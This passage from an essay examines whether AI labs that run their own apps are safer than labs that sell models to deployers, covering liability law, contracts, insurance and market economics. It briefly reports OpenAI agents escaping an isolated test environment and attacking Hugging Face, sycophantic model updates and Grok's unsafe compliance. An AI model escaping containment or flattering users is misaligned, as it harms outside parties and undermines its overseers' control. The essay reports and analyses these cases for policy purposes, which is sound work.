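Cheating on tasks is also quite different from the harms in the lawsuits. Gray Swan's tests for sycophancy and for "dark patterns", or manipulative tactics, would be closer to those harms. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, where lower is better. But even these tests cover only the model, so they can't detect extra care that a lab takes in its own app.

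A good score doesn't rule out serious harm either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). A lab that only sold models would also have to test them, so this kind of harm has little to do with owning ChatGPT.

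### Why counting incidents doesn't help much

Comparing harm by counting lawsuits or news reports can mislead, because the products differ enormously in size. Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in 10 million of them each year, while another has 5 million users and seriously harms one in a million. The first harms 50 people a year and the second 5. Counting cases would make the first look ten times as dangerous, even though each of its users is a tenth as likely to be harmed.

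Harm in a lab's own app is also easier to trace to the lab than harm in another company's app that runs on its model. So integrated labs will look worse than model sellers in any list of incidents, even if their products are equally safe.

Published safety policies are easier to compare than incidents, but a company can write a long framework and spend little on following it, or spend heavily on safety and publish nothing. None of the index's 37 indicators measures what a company spends on making its own products safe. Policies can also change, and the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels.

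### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start with each lab reporting what it spends on safety testing, monitoring and staff, with separate figures for the model, its own products and customers' products. I know of no lab that publishes these figures. The labs would need to use the same definitions, because otherwise a lab could count ordinary quality control as safety work.

The test would also need the rate of harm in each channel. OpenAI has estimated something like this for ChatGPT. In October 2025, it reported that about 0.15% of weekly users, or more than a million people out of around 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A matching figure for apps built on its API would allow a comparison, which would be more useful if OpenAI also reported how often the model answered badly.

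The users would have to be comparable too. Researchers could partly achieve this by sending the same questions to the lab's own app and to customers' apps that run the same model, from accounts with the same stated ages and in conversations of the same length.

The most convincing evidence would come from a change in ownership. Suppose a lab sells its model to makers of tutoring and health apps, then launches its own tutoring app. Researchers could compare how its spending and rate of harmful answers changed in tutoring and in health, where it still only sold the model. Improvements to the shared model would affect both fields, so this comparison would isolate the care that went into the product.

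To find out whether ownership also leads to a safer model, researchers would need to follow a lab that had only sold models and then launched its first product. Cohere made roughly this change when it introduced its workplace assistant, North. Data on its safety spending before and after the launch would be useful, though a single company could have changed its spending for many other reasons.

Serious harms are rare, so the samples would have to be very large. Suppose a lab's own app causes one serious harm in every million conversations and its customers' apps cause two. In 10 million conversations from each channel, researchers would expect to find 10 cases and 20 cases. If the two channels were equally safe, chance alone would split 30 cases at least that unevenly about one time in ten. With 100 million conversations from each, the expected counts would be 100 and 200, a gap that chance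 would be very unlikely to produce. The largest labs process enough conversations for a test of that size, but outside researchers can't run it without the labs' records.

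## Can integration raise total harm even if each use is safer?

Counting harms per million conversations shows which product is safer to use. Total harm also depends on how many conversations people have, and integration can raise that number by making the product cheaper.

### Two profit margins

When a lab without rivals sells to a deployer without rivals, each adds its own profit margin and the customer pays both. Economists call this double marginalization, and *Double Markups, Information, and Vertical Mergers* (Loertscher and Marx, 2022) cites a 1950 paper by Joseph Spengler on it.

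Suppose people would have 10 million consultations a month with a medical app if it were free, and a million fewer for each dollar it charges. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither the model nor the app costs anything to run. If the lab charges the deployer *w* dollars per consultation and the deployer sells *q* million, the deployer's profit in millions is

(10 − *q* − *w*) × *q*

which is highest when *q* is (10 − *w*)/2. The lab can foresee this, so it chooses the fee that makes *w* × (10 − *w*)/2 as large as possible, which is $5. The deployer adds a margin of $2.50. A merged company has no fee to pass on, so it simply maximizes (10 − *q*) × *q*.

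| | Lab's fee | Price to customers | Consultations a month | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | $5 | $7.50 | 2.5 million | $18.75 million |
| Merged company | None | $5 | 5 million | $25 million |

Customers pay less and the owners earn more, which is one reason competition authorities have tended to view vertical mergers favorably. Loertscher and Marx quote a statement in US guidelines from 2020 that such mergers "often benefit consumers" in this way.

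But the number of consultations has doubled, so total harm falls only if harm per consultation falls by more than half. Suppose one in 100,000 consultations with the separate firms' app causes a serious injury, for a total of 25 a month. If the merged company makes each consultation 40% safer, twice as many consultations will cause 30 a month.

The merger can still benefit society. The people who have the extra 2.5 million consultations value them at between $5 and $7.50 each, or about $15.6 million in total. The merger also adds five injuries, so society gains unless each injury costs more than about $3.1 million. If the merger didn't improve safety at all, it would add 25 injuries, and society would lose if each cost more than $625,000.

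Liability also limits the increase in use, because a company that pays for injuries charges more. If the merged company expected to pay $5 in damages per consultation, it would charge $7.50 and sell 2.5 million consultations, the same as two separate firms that paid no damages.

### How much cheaper would an AI product get?

Competition at either stage can remove one of the margins. If several labs offer equally good models and compete on price, the fee falls to the cost of running the model, which is zero in this example. The deployer already charges $5, so a merger doesn't change the price or the number of consultations. The same is true if the lab has no rivals but many deployers sell identical apps. If competition lowers the lab's fee only to $1, the separate firms sell 4.5 million consultations. A merger then raises use by 11%, and a 10% reduction in harm per consultation is enough to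 keep total harm from rising.

Separate firms can also avoid the problem through their contract. In *The ups and downs of vertical merger control*, the economics consultancy Oxera gives the example of a supplier that charges a fixed license fee and only its own cost for each unit. The deployer then has no reason to limit sales to save on fees.

Labs usually charge API customers by the token, a small chunk of text, so a double margin is possible, and its size probably depends on how advanced the model is. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. The cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what such a model had cost two years earlier. But the most popular closed models stayed at the same price after release, and open models with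 similar test scores were about 90% cheaper. Developers who don't need the latest capabilities can therefore buy access at close to cost, while those who need the best model may pay a large margin.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, likewise finds no steady fall in the price of flagship models, although the market became much less concentrated over three years, going from the equivalent of about two equal-sized firms to about five on the standard index of concentration. Economists at the Toulouse School of Economics read labs' simple per-token pricing as a sign that the labs are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, the labs' margins are smaller than a monopolist's.

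Lower prices may not increase use much, either. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one provider of an open model cuts its price by 10%, its traffic rises by about 11%. Much of that increase comes from other providers, so total use rises by less. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But it compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price.

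In the medical example, the merger cuts the price by a third. With the first estimate, use would rise by about 57% instead of doubling, and the app would have to become 36% safer to keep total harm from rising. With the second, it would have to become only 2% or 3% safer. Both estimates describe businesses that buy access to models, and use could rise more over several years as more firms learn to use AI.

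A merger can even raise some prices. Microeconomic Insights' *Effects of vertical mergers on competition* summarizes research on carbonated drinks that found this risk when a company selling several brands merges with only some of its suppliers. The merged company earns more on the brands it supplies itself, so it has a reason to raise the prices of the others to steer customers away from them. If a lab bought an app that lets users choose between several labs' models, it could steer users away from its rivals' models in the same way.

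### When faster progress is itself the danger

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, applies a similar worry to the whole industry. Competition law usually allows mergers between a supplier and its customer but is stricter about mergers between rivals, on the assumption that faster progress and lower prices are good. AI Impacts argues that if AI could threaten humanity's survival, the law should be stricter about mergers between suppliers and customers and more lenient about mergers between rivals.

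Its essay imagines five companies that each control one stage of AI development: chips, operating systems, training data, base models and fine-tuning. If any one company became alarmed, it could slow the others down, because they would have no other supplier. If one company owned all five stages, the decision to slow down would depend on that company's judgment.

If each of the five companies independently has a 30% chance of being cautious enough to refuse, the chance that at least one refuses is 83%, compared with 30% for a single owner. The five companies would slow AI down even if none of them cared about safety, because each would add its own margin to the price. In the medical example, a chain of five monopolies would sell only about 0.3 million consultations a month.

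Most stages of the AI industry have several competing firms, which weakens this argument. With three rivals at each stage, a refusal stops the industry only if all three firms at that stage refuse, and the chance of that happening at one or more stages is about 13%. Three fully integrated companies would all refuse only about 3% of the time. Separation therefore still makes a stop more likely, but the industry would probably continue in either case.

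In the US military's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and xAI agreed to allow this, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). A refusal can still leave the buyer worse off if the alternative is worse. A defense analyst told the newspaper that Grok wasn't as good as Claude at the tasks that mattered to the military. The American Bazaar reports that Reuters reviewed more than 400 federal uses of AI for 2025 and found Grok in only three.

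Combining a model with a product also removes only a minor bottleneck. If a tutoring app refuses to buy access to a lab's model, the lab loses some revenue but can go on training, whereas a chipmaker that refuses to sell can hold up the lab's next model.

A reader who commented on *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* partly agreed, but thought the centralization of the supply chain mattered more, because a few central companies are easier to control. A government that wanted to slow AI might prefer supervising three integrated labs to supervising hundreds of firms. Centralization only helps if the government is willing to act, whereas AI Impacts wants private companies to be able to hold each other back.

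Labs could also slow down together without merging. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs test models jointly, share information and pool resources, but warns that fear of antitrust law may deter them.

### Losing an outside check

A company that buys a model for its product has a reason to look for the model's faults, since its customers will suffer from them. When the lab owns the product, the lab's own employees decide whether the model is good enough. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its own testers' concerns.

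Microsoft's handling of Grok 4 is the clearest case of a buyer holding back a supplier's model. xAI launched Grok 4 in early July 2025, days after its chatbot had posted praise of Hitler on X. Microsoft had been about to offer the model to its cloud customers, but spent the month attacking it to find weaknesses. Warren (2025) reports in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that one person described some of the early results as "very ugly". Microsoft then planned to give only a handful of customers access.

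Microsoft released Grok 4 more widely at the end of September. Its *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* describes safety tests, a month of joint work with xAI on responsible design, and a Microsoft content filter that is on by default. The same model reached xAI's own users almost three months before most of Microsoft's customers, who also got an extra filter. We would expect the opposite if labs took the most care with their own products. But Microsoft has far more money and expertise than a typical deployer, and it became cautious only after a public scandal.

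The US government has also tested the models it buys. FedScoop reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, set up a safety team and its own method of attacking models to find flaws. According to The Wall Street Journal, the GSA found in testing that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance" and kept Grok off a site where federal employees can try different models.

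Independent testing helps only if the buyer's leaders act on the results, and the Pentagon went ahead with Grok despite similar warnings. The newspaper reports that a National Security Agency review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that didn't apply to models such as Claude, and that the Pentagon's own responsible-AI team had circulated memos about Grok's safety. The head of that team resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. That month the Pentagon signed an agreement to let Grok into classified systems, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

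A buyer's complaints also carry more weight if the buyer can switch to another supplier. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, firms that build on AI models told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2023 that switching was relatively easy, though the CMA wasn't sure it would stay that way. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of the firms buying models through Microsoft's cloud in mid-2025 used more than one model in a month, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model.

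When deployers do switch, they seem to do it mainly for price or ability. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) uses this example to show that a large enough price gap can overcome the cost of switching. On OpenRouter, xAI took a lot of business from Google and Anthropic in late August 2025 with a new coding model, less than two months after the Hitler posts. The model's success suggests that the posts didn't put many developers off xAI, though a coding model may not share the chatbot's faults.

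So the threat to switch probably protects users best when a fault also hurts the deployer. Competition among deployers can add to that pressure. In Tsoy's model, each deployer pays for safety to win customers from the others.

When the lab and the deployer are separate firms, at least two companies also have records of what went wrong. If a lab's own app gives dangerous answers, the lab may be the only one that knows how often, and it can keep the figures private. A separate deployer may also stay quiet to protect its brand, but it can complain to the lab, tell a regulator or give evidence in court. Outsiders can test either kind of product, as PIRG did with the talking bears, but they can't see how many real users got the same answers.

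Investment can weaken a buyer's independence even without a merger. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies got large stakes, shares of revenue and, in some cases, a say in the labs' decisions. They also got technical information that other companies may not have. This information could help them spot a model's flaws, but their stakes and revenue shares give them a reason to want the model to sell. Warren notes that Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out, while it held Grok 4 back. Microsoft may be favoring a company it partly owns, or OpenAI's models may have caused it less concern.

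The FTC staff report is about competition and doesn't measure safety. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024) is more relevant. It warns that a few large technology companies are becoming active at every stage, from computing power to finished products, and that finance, healthcare and defense could come to depend too heavily on them. If most hospitals used one company's model and app, a single fault could affect all of them at once. The CMA therefore wants real choice among models and the products built on them.

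Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, disagrees with regulators and thinks the partnerships are most likely an efficient division of labor, in which the big platforms supply money and computing power and the developers specialize in models and applications. If so, partnerships may provide many of the benefits of integration while leaving a separate company to test the model.

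### Harm larger than any company

An outside check matters most for harms so large that no company could pay for them. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is only $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $25 billion a year but would be worth at most $500 million a year to the owners. The lab is as judgment-proof as a start-up with $20 million that causes a $1 billion accident, because each could pay for only 2% of the damage.

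Owning the product would add nothing to this incentive if courts could take everything the lab had, no matter who ran the product. If courts could reach only the company that ran the product, taking over the product would raise what the lab was willing to spend from nothing to $500 million. The lab would still ignore 98% of the harm unless the law changed what it had to pay before a disaster or made other companies share the cost.

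Victims would probably collect much less than $1 trillion. A lab's market value depends largely on the profits investors expect, and a disaster would wipe out most of those profits. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026 would have covered about 0.25% of the damage.

The people who run a lab have a stronger reason than money to prevent a disaster like this, since they and their families would have to live through it. But the people who run a lab that only sells its model have the same reason. Competition can weaken this motive at both kinds of lab, because a lab that expects a rival to build the same dangerous model may see little point in holding back. Felstead warns that this pressure could lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

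## Can law and contracts make a separate model seller equally careful?

The law could make a pure model seller about as careful as an integrated lab by making the seller pay whenever its model hurts somebody. But when another company's product does the damage, that company is usually the first to face a claim.

### Who pays when another company runs the product?

A deployer can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. Air Canada tried this after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as Blycha and colleagues note. Suing the company that supplied the AI is harder but possible. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent.

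When a product injures someone in the United States, courts apply the component-part doctrine to companies that supplied only a part of it. A part maker can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, as when a flawed tire bursts on a truck. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the product's design, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

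Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, finds that courts have rarely made suppliers pay for flaws in somebody else's design. For example, they have consistently refused to require Teflon's manufacturer to research whether the coating is safe in medical implants. The company developed Teflon for industry and sold very little of it to implant makers, so the research would probably have cost far more than those sales earned. A duty to do the research would have given the company a strong reason to stop selling Teflon for implants, including good ones. Fischer thinks a supplier should still test its product for the uses it intends. By that reasoning, a lab that advertises its model to hospitals should test it on medical questions.

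Courts can also divide the work of preventing an accident. In *Beauchamp v. Russell* (1982), a man was trying to unjam a box-stacking machine. It was switched off, but air still in its lines closed the plates on him. The court let a jury decide whether the maker of the machine's air valve should have warned the company that built the machine. The valve maker was best placed to learn about the danger, and the machine's builder to add a safeguard. Under a similar rule, the lab in the painkiller example would test for wrong doses and warn its customers, and the parenting app's maker would add a dose check.

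Dividing the work can also waste money. Fischer quotes an example in which one company can find a danger and warn of it for $23, another can then remove it for $25, and the expected damages are $35. Each company does its part because its own cost is less than $35, so together they spend $48 to prevent $35 of harm. A single owner would bear the whole cost, and so would pay the damages instead. If the expected damages are $24, the first company still pays $23 for the warning, but the second ignores it because removing the danger costs more than the damages. The warning then prevents no harm, and the total loss is $47.

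### The claim against Google

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death gave a court a chance to apply the doctrine to AI. Google argued that none of its technology was part of the app.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted part of that argument in its May 2025 order. It agreed that Google hadn't supplied a component of the app if Character.AI had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the model was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed AI technology and intellectual property to the app. The court cited the computing power Google provided as evidence that it had substantially participated. Garcia alleged that the app wouldn't have been a product without that computing power. The alleged defect was that the chatbot seemed so human that her son read too much into what it wrote.

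The court contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The judge in that case decided that that alone wasn't substantial participation, because most parts have to fit a finished product. An ordinary API sale probably wouldn't be enough either. A lab whose engineers adapt a model for one customer would be at greater legal risk than one that lets anybody sign up and never speaks to them. If so, a lab could reduce its risk by learning less about its customers' products, which would make it harder to prevent harm.

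Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character.AI, a claim that requires both actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. The court decided that Google's internal research into the dangers of its models could support the conclusion that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. That decision could discourage labs from studying their models' dangers or writing down what they find. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google might have been able to show later that somebody had dealt with the concerns its research raised.

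The settlement means no court will decide in this case whether Google supplied a part of the app or whether the model was defective. The order came from a trial court at an early stage, and other courts don't have to follow it.

The order also left open how far a model itself can be a defective product. The court treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's defects, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Goldman thinks this distinction makes no sense. If other courts adopt the distinction, model sellers could benefit, because the deployer usually designs the age checks while the model generates the text.

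Goldman reads the order as suggesting that any lab that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for their products. He warns that this would force labs to offer only their own products. If he is right, a rule meant to make separate model sellers more careful would also reduce their number.

### Europe's new product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives people a clearer claim against model sellers. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

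Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the parenting app's maker is the manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. The lab's model counts as a component, even though it is intangible. If a defect in the model made the app defective, both companies are liable, and a victim can collect the full amount from either. If the families win $10 million and the app's maker has only $2 million, the lab would have to pay the other $8 million.

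That is almost the same as residual liability. The Directive therefore solves the judgment-proof deployer problem for harm caused by a defective model, as long as the lab can pay the damages.

The two companies can't use a contract to take away the families' rights, and the lab can't reduce what it owes them by arguing that someone else also made a mistake. But the companies can agree that the app's maker will repay the lab. That promise is worth little if the app's maker is insolvent, so the lab has a reason to check its customers' finances or require them to buy insurance.

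A component maker has a defense if the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions caused the defect. If the app's maker told the model never to suggest seeing a doctor, the lab could argue that this instruction caused the harm. The family could answer that a safe model would have refused to follow it. Disputes like this will probably decide how much the Directive changes labs' incentives.

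The Directive also helps victims who can't inspect how a product works. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that one is likely. The court must then presume the defect, though the company can try to disprove it. It is less clear how much these rules would help a family show that the model, rather than the rest of the app, was at fault.

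Companies remain responsible for software while they control it, including for failing to supply updates needed for safety. This matters for labs that keep their models on their own servers, because they can keep changing those models. But releasing a better model doesn't by itself make the older one defective. OpenAI's release of GPT-5, for instance, wouldn't have been enough to prove that the GPT-4o in FoloToy's bear was defective.

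The Directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody developed or supplied as part of a business, such as a small model published by a volunteer. A company such as Meta might not be exempt, because the Directive treats free distribution as commercial if it is part of the company's business. A deployer that substantially changes a published model outside the developer's control counts as a manufacturer itself.

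Some losses aren't covered. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would be liable for injuries, but not for money the agent lost. It reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

The rules also depend on national laws, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has adopted it. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting this one, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on October 27. Austria still had no government bill five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. For a while, a family's claim against a lab may depend on where in the EU they live.

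The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want a new liability law, while center-right members say the EU already has enough rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member wants the law to cover development and testing too. Such a law could cover cases like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

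### Duties that apply before anybody gets hurt

Regulators can also require safety work directly. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. This gives those companies, which know more about how people use their products, some of the lab's knowledge as well. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

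For "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, most of the duties fall on the company that offers the system under its own name. A company that adapts a general-purpose system to such a use takes on the same duties. Its suppliers must agree in writing to give it the information and technical help it needs.

Fines under the Act go to governments, so they don't compensate victims. But breaking a safety rule can also make a company easier to sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

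Authorities began enforcing the AI Act on August 2, 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). An amendment has since moved the deadline for most stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act, but most duties for companies that use those models in high-risk systems won't apply until then.

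In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule for deployers alone can backfire, so regulating developers first is safer. Suppose a rule requires the developer to contribute 0.4 to the product's safety and requires nothing from the deployer. The deployer still adds its usual 0.25, so the product's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.65. In Tsoy's model, however, the deployer does less when the developer does more, so the product gets safer only if the developer's work goes beyond the deployer's own target.

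California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, though New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until January 2027. These duties apply to the company that develops the model, so Anthropic has to meet them whether people use Claude in its own app or a customer's.

The penalties are too small to matter much by themselves. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. Published frameworks may have more effect, because customers, reporters and courts can compare them with what a lab did.

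### What the two companies can settle by contract

Contracts can deal with problems that the law leaves open, but labs usually write the terms.

| Arrangement | Problem it can help with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The lab doesn't know what the product is for | The lab has to check and enforce it |
| Cap on the lab's liability | None of the safety problems | The deployer may not be able to pay |
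| Promise by the lab to cover claims | The deployer can't see how careful the lab was | It usually covers copyright rather than injuries |
| Shared recall costs | Neither company can see the other's safety work | Somebody has to trace the fault |
| Insurance | The deployer can't afford the damages | Many insurers exclude AI |

Usage policies restrict what deployers may do with a model and give a lab grounds to cut off a customer, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. A lab can also use them to make the deployer responsible for users' safety, but accepting that responsibility doesn't make a deployer with few assets any better able to pay.

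Suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid them over the past year. If the parenting app paid the lab $200,000 and then had to pay families $10 million, it could recover at most 2% of that from the lab. Many contracts also require the customer to cover the supplier's costs if somebody sues the supplier over the customer's product. These terms don't bind the injured child, who never agreed to them. But if her family sues only the app's maker, the lab bears almost none of the cost.

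Labs have been more generous about copyright. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over what the AI wrote, and to pay any damages. It later extended the promise to customers who use its cloud service to build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made similar promises.

This kind of promise, called an indemnity, helps when customers can't see how careful a supplier has been. A customer can't inspect a model's training data, but a supplier that will pay for infringement has a reason to prevent it. Microsoft also requires customers to keep its safety filters on, which gives them a reason to be careful too. Cooper and Ross found that warranties covering only part of a loss similarly give both sides a reason to be careful.

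Labs could make the same promise about injuries, but two differences make it less attractive. Copyright claims depend heavily on how the lab trained its model, whereas a wrong dose may come from the app's instructions or from what the parent typed. Business customers also demanded protection from copyright claims because they were worried about publishers and record companies, which can afford long lawsuits, while families with an injured child may be less of a threat.

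When manufacturers share the cost of a recall, each has a reason to avoid defects, provided they can trace what went wrong. An AI lab and an app company could trace a failure by repeating the question that caused it, with and without the app's instructions. Suppose the model gives an adult dose in 40 out of 1,000 repetitions with the parenting app's instructions and in 38 without them. The contract could then make the lab pay 95% of the cost of withdrawing the feature and testing a replacement. If the model gave the adult dose only four times without the instructions, the lab would pay 10%.

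This method needs a record of the original conversation and access to the same version of the model. A contract that forbids the lab from keeping conversations would make the method harder to use, unless the app's maker kept its own copy. It also works less well when neither the model nor the instructions alone would have caused the error.

### Who will insure an AI product?

Insurance can pay victims when the deployer can't. It may also make the product safer if the insurer charges careful companies less, as insurers did with Texas oil producers.

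The deployer with $20 million in the earlier example faced a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage, so it made neither of the two fixes. Suppose the law required it to insure the full amount, and the insurer charged the damages it expected to pay. With neither fix, the premium would be $10 million a year. If the insurer can check the product fix, that fix saves the deployer $3 million in premiums and costs $1 million, so the deployer makes it.

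The model fix is harder to encourage through insurance. If the insurer can't confirm that the lab has made it, the premium doesn't fall and the deployer won't pay for it. But an insurer that covers many apps built on the same model could test the model once and use the result for all of them, which would make it better placed than a small deployer to check the lab's work.

Having one model in so many products also makes AI difficult to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 apps, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are unrelated, the cost will hardly ever exceed $20 million. If the apps all use the same model and only ever fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

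In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms that many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A deployer whose insurer adopts these exclusions may be uninsured for harm its chatbot causes. Munich Re, Armilla and others sell separate coverage for AI failures, but a deployer has to know it needs this coverage and be able to afford it.

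### Making labs pay for their customers' harm

US lawmakers could make labs pay any damages their customers can't, even without proof that the model was defective. In Hay and Spier's theory, this rule leads to safer models but leaves poor customers careless, so the lab or an insurer would still have to supervise them.

Even the largest labs couldn't pay for some disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026 would just about have covered the damage from the hurricane.

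Friedman proposes that when a frontier lab causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier labs should pay the rest. US insurers already do something similar through guaranty associations, which pay claims when a member fails. Each lab's share would depend on how risky that lab was. The labs would therefore have a reason to watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools that make models safer.

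Suppose five labs are each worth $1 trillion, and one has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $16 trillion of damage. A safeguard that halved the risk would save society $8 billion a year. On its own, the lab would pay at most $500 million a year for it. If the other four could also lose everything, the safeguard would be worth another $500 million a year to each of them. Together, the five labs would pay up to $2.5 billion a year, which is still less than a third of the benefit to society.

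Friedman considers the objection that a lab might take more risks if its rivals had to help pay for harm it caused. The simplest answer is that the rivals would pay nothing until the lab had used up all its own money, so its owners would lose as much as they do now. Friedman recognizes that it might sometimes be better to keep the lab going, for example if it were close to an important safety discovery. The rivals could then start paying sooner, and the lab could repay them over time.

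Getting the rivals to supervise each other may be the harder part. Each of the four labs would benefit if another did the checking, so all of them might do too little. They would also need information that competitors normally keep secret. Friedman suggests estimating a lab's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue, but those figures measure a lab's size rather than its care. A large lab couldn't lower its share by testing its models better unless the formula also counted testing.

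The plan would also be hard to carry out after a disaster as large as the pandemic. The other four labs would owe $15 trillion, nearly four times what they were worth. A government might hesitate to bankrupt a whole industry, and labs that expected it to back down would have less reason to supervise each other.

The EU's Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. If labs paid for such a scheme through a flat fee, victims would get money but no lab would gain from being safer.

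### Treating a lab like an online marketplace

In 2020 a California appeals court decided that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded and badly burned the woman who had bought it. A company based in Hong Kong had sold the battery through Amazon's website, and Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it. The Hong Kong company never appeared in court. But in 2021 the Texas Supreme Court decided that Amazon wasn't the seller of a remote control whose battery a toddler had swallowed, because Amazon had never owned the remote.

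A lab that sells API access has some of the same power as Amazon. It charges for each request and can cut off a dangerous product. But Amazon's customers know they are buying from Amazon, and its warehouses handle the whole product, whereas a lab may see only text and not know that it came from a toy. The comparison works better for a cloud provider that sells finished AI agents, or for a lab whose own app offers chatbots made by other companies.

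The Directive has a narrower rule for distributors that could be adapted to labs. If a victim can't identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU, the distributor is liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month. Some online marketplaces face the same rule. If labs had to name the business behind each app or pay for the harm, they would have good reason to ask new developers for more than an email address and a credit card. A lab that could name the business would not be liable under this rule for its customer's mistakes.

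Zennyo found that making a platform share the damages its sellers owe can also lead the sellers to take less care. Requiring a lab to identify its customers has less of this effect, because a deployer that the lab has named is still fully liable.

### Rules for both companies at once

Regulators could set one safety standard for models and another for the products built on them. In Laufer and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a law requiring each company to contribute 0.5 would end the prisoner's dilemma between the companies and make the product as safe as a single owner would make it.

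Such standards help when companies can't check each other's work, but only if a regulator or an independent auditor can. They can work even when the deployer couldn't pay damages, because an inspector can take a dangerous app off the market before it hurts anybody. They are weakest against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI, for example, had no pre-launch test for sycophancy when it released an update that made its model flatter users. Liability can cover such dangers without anyone having to name them in advance, so the two approaches work better together.

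### What it costs to hold the lab responsible

A lab that has to pay for its customers' accidents will charge all its customers more, and Hay and Spier showed that this can drive away the harmless ones first. Labs could reduce this problem by charging less to customers that carry insurance or pass an inspection, much as they already offer special terms to large customers.

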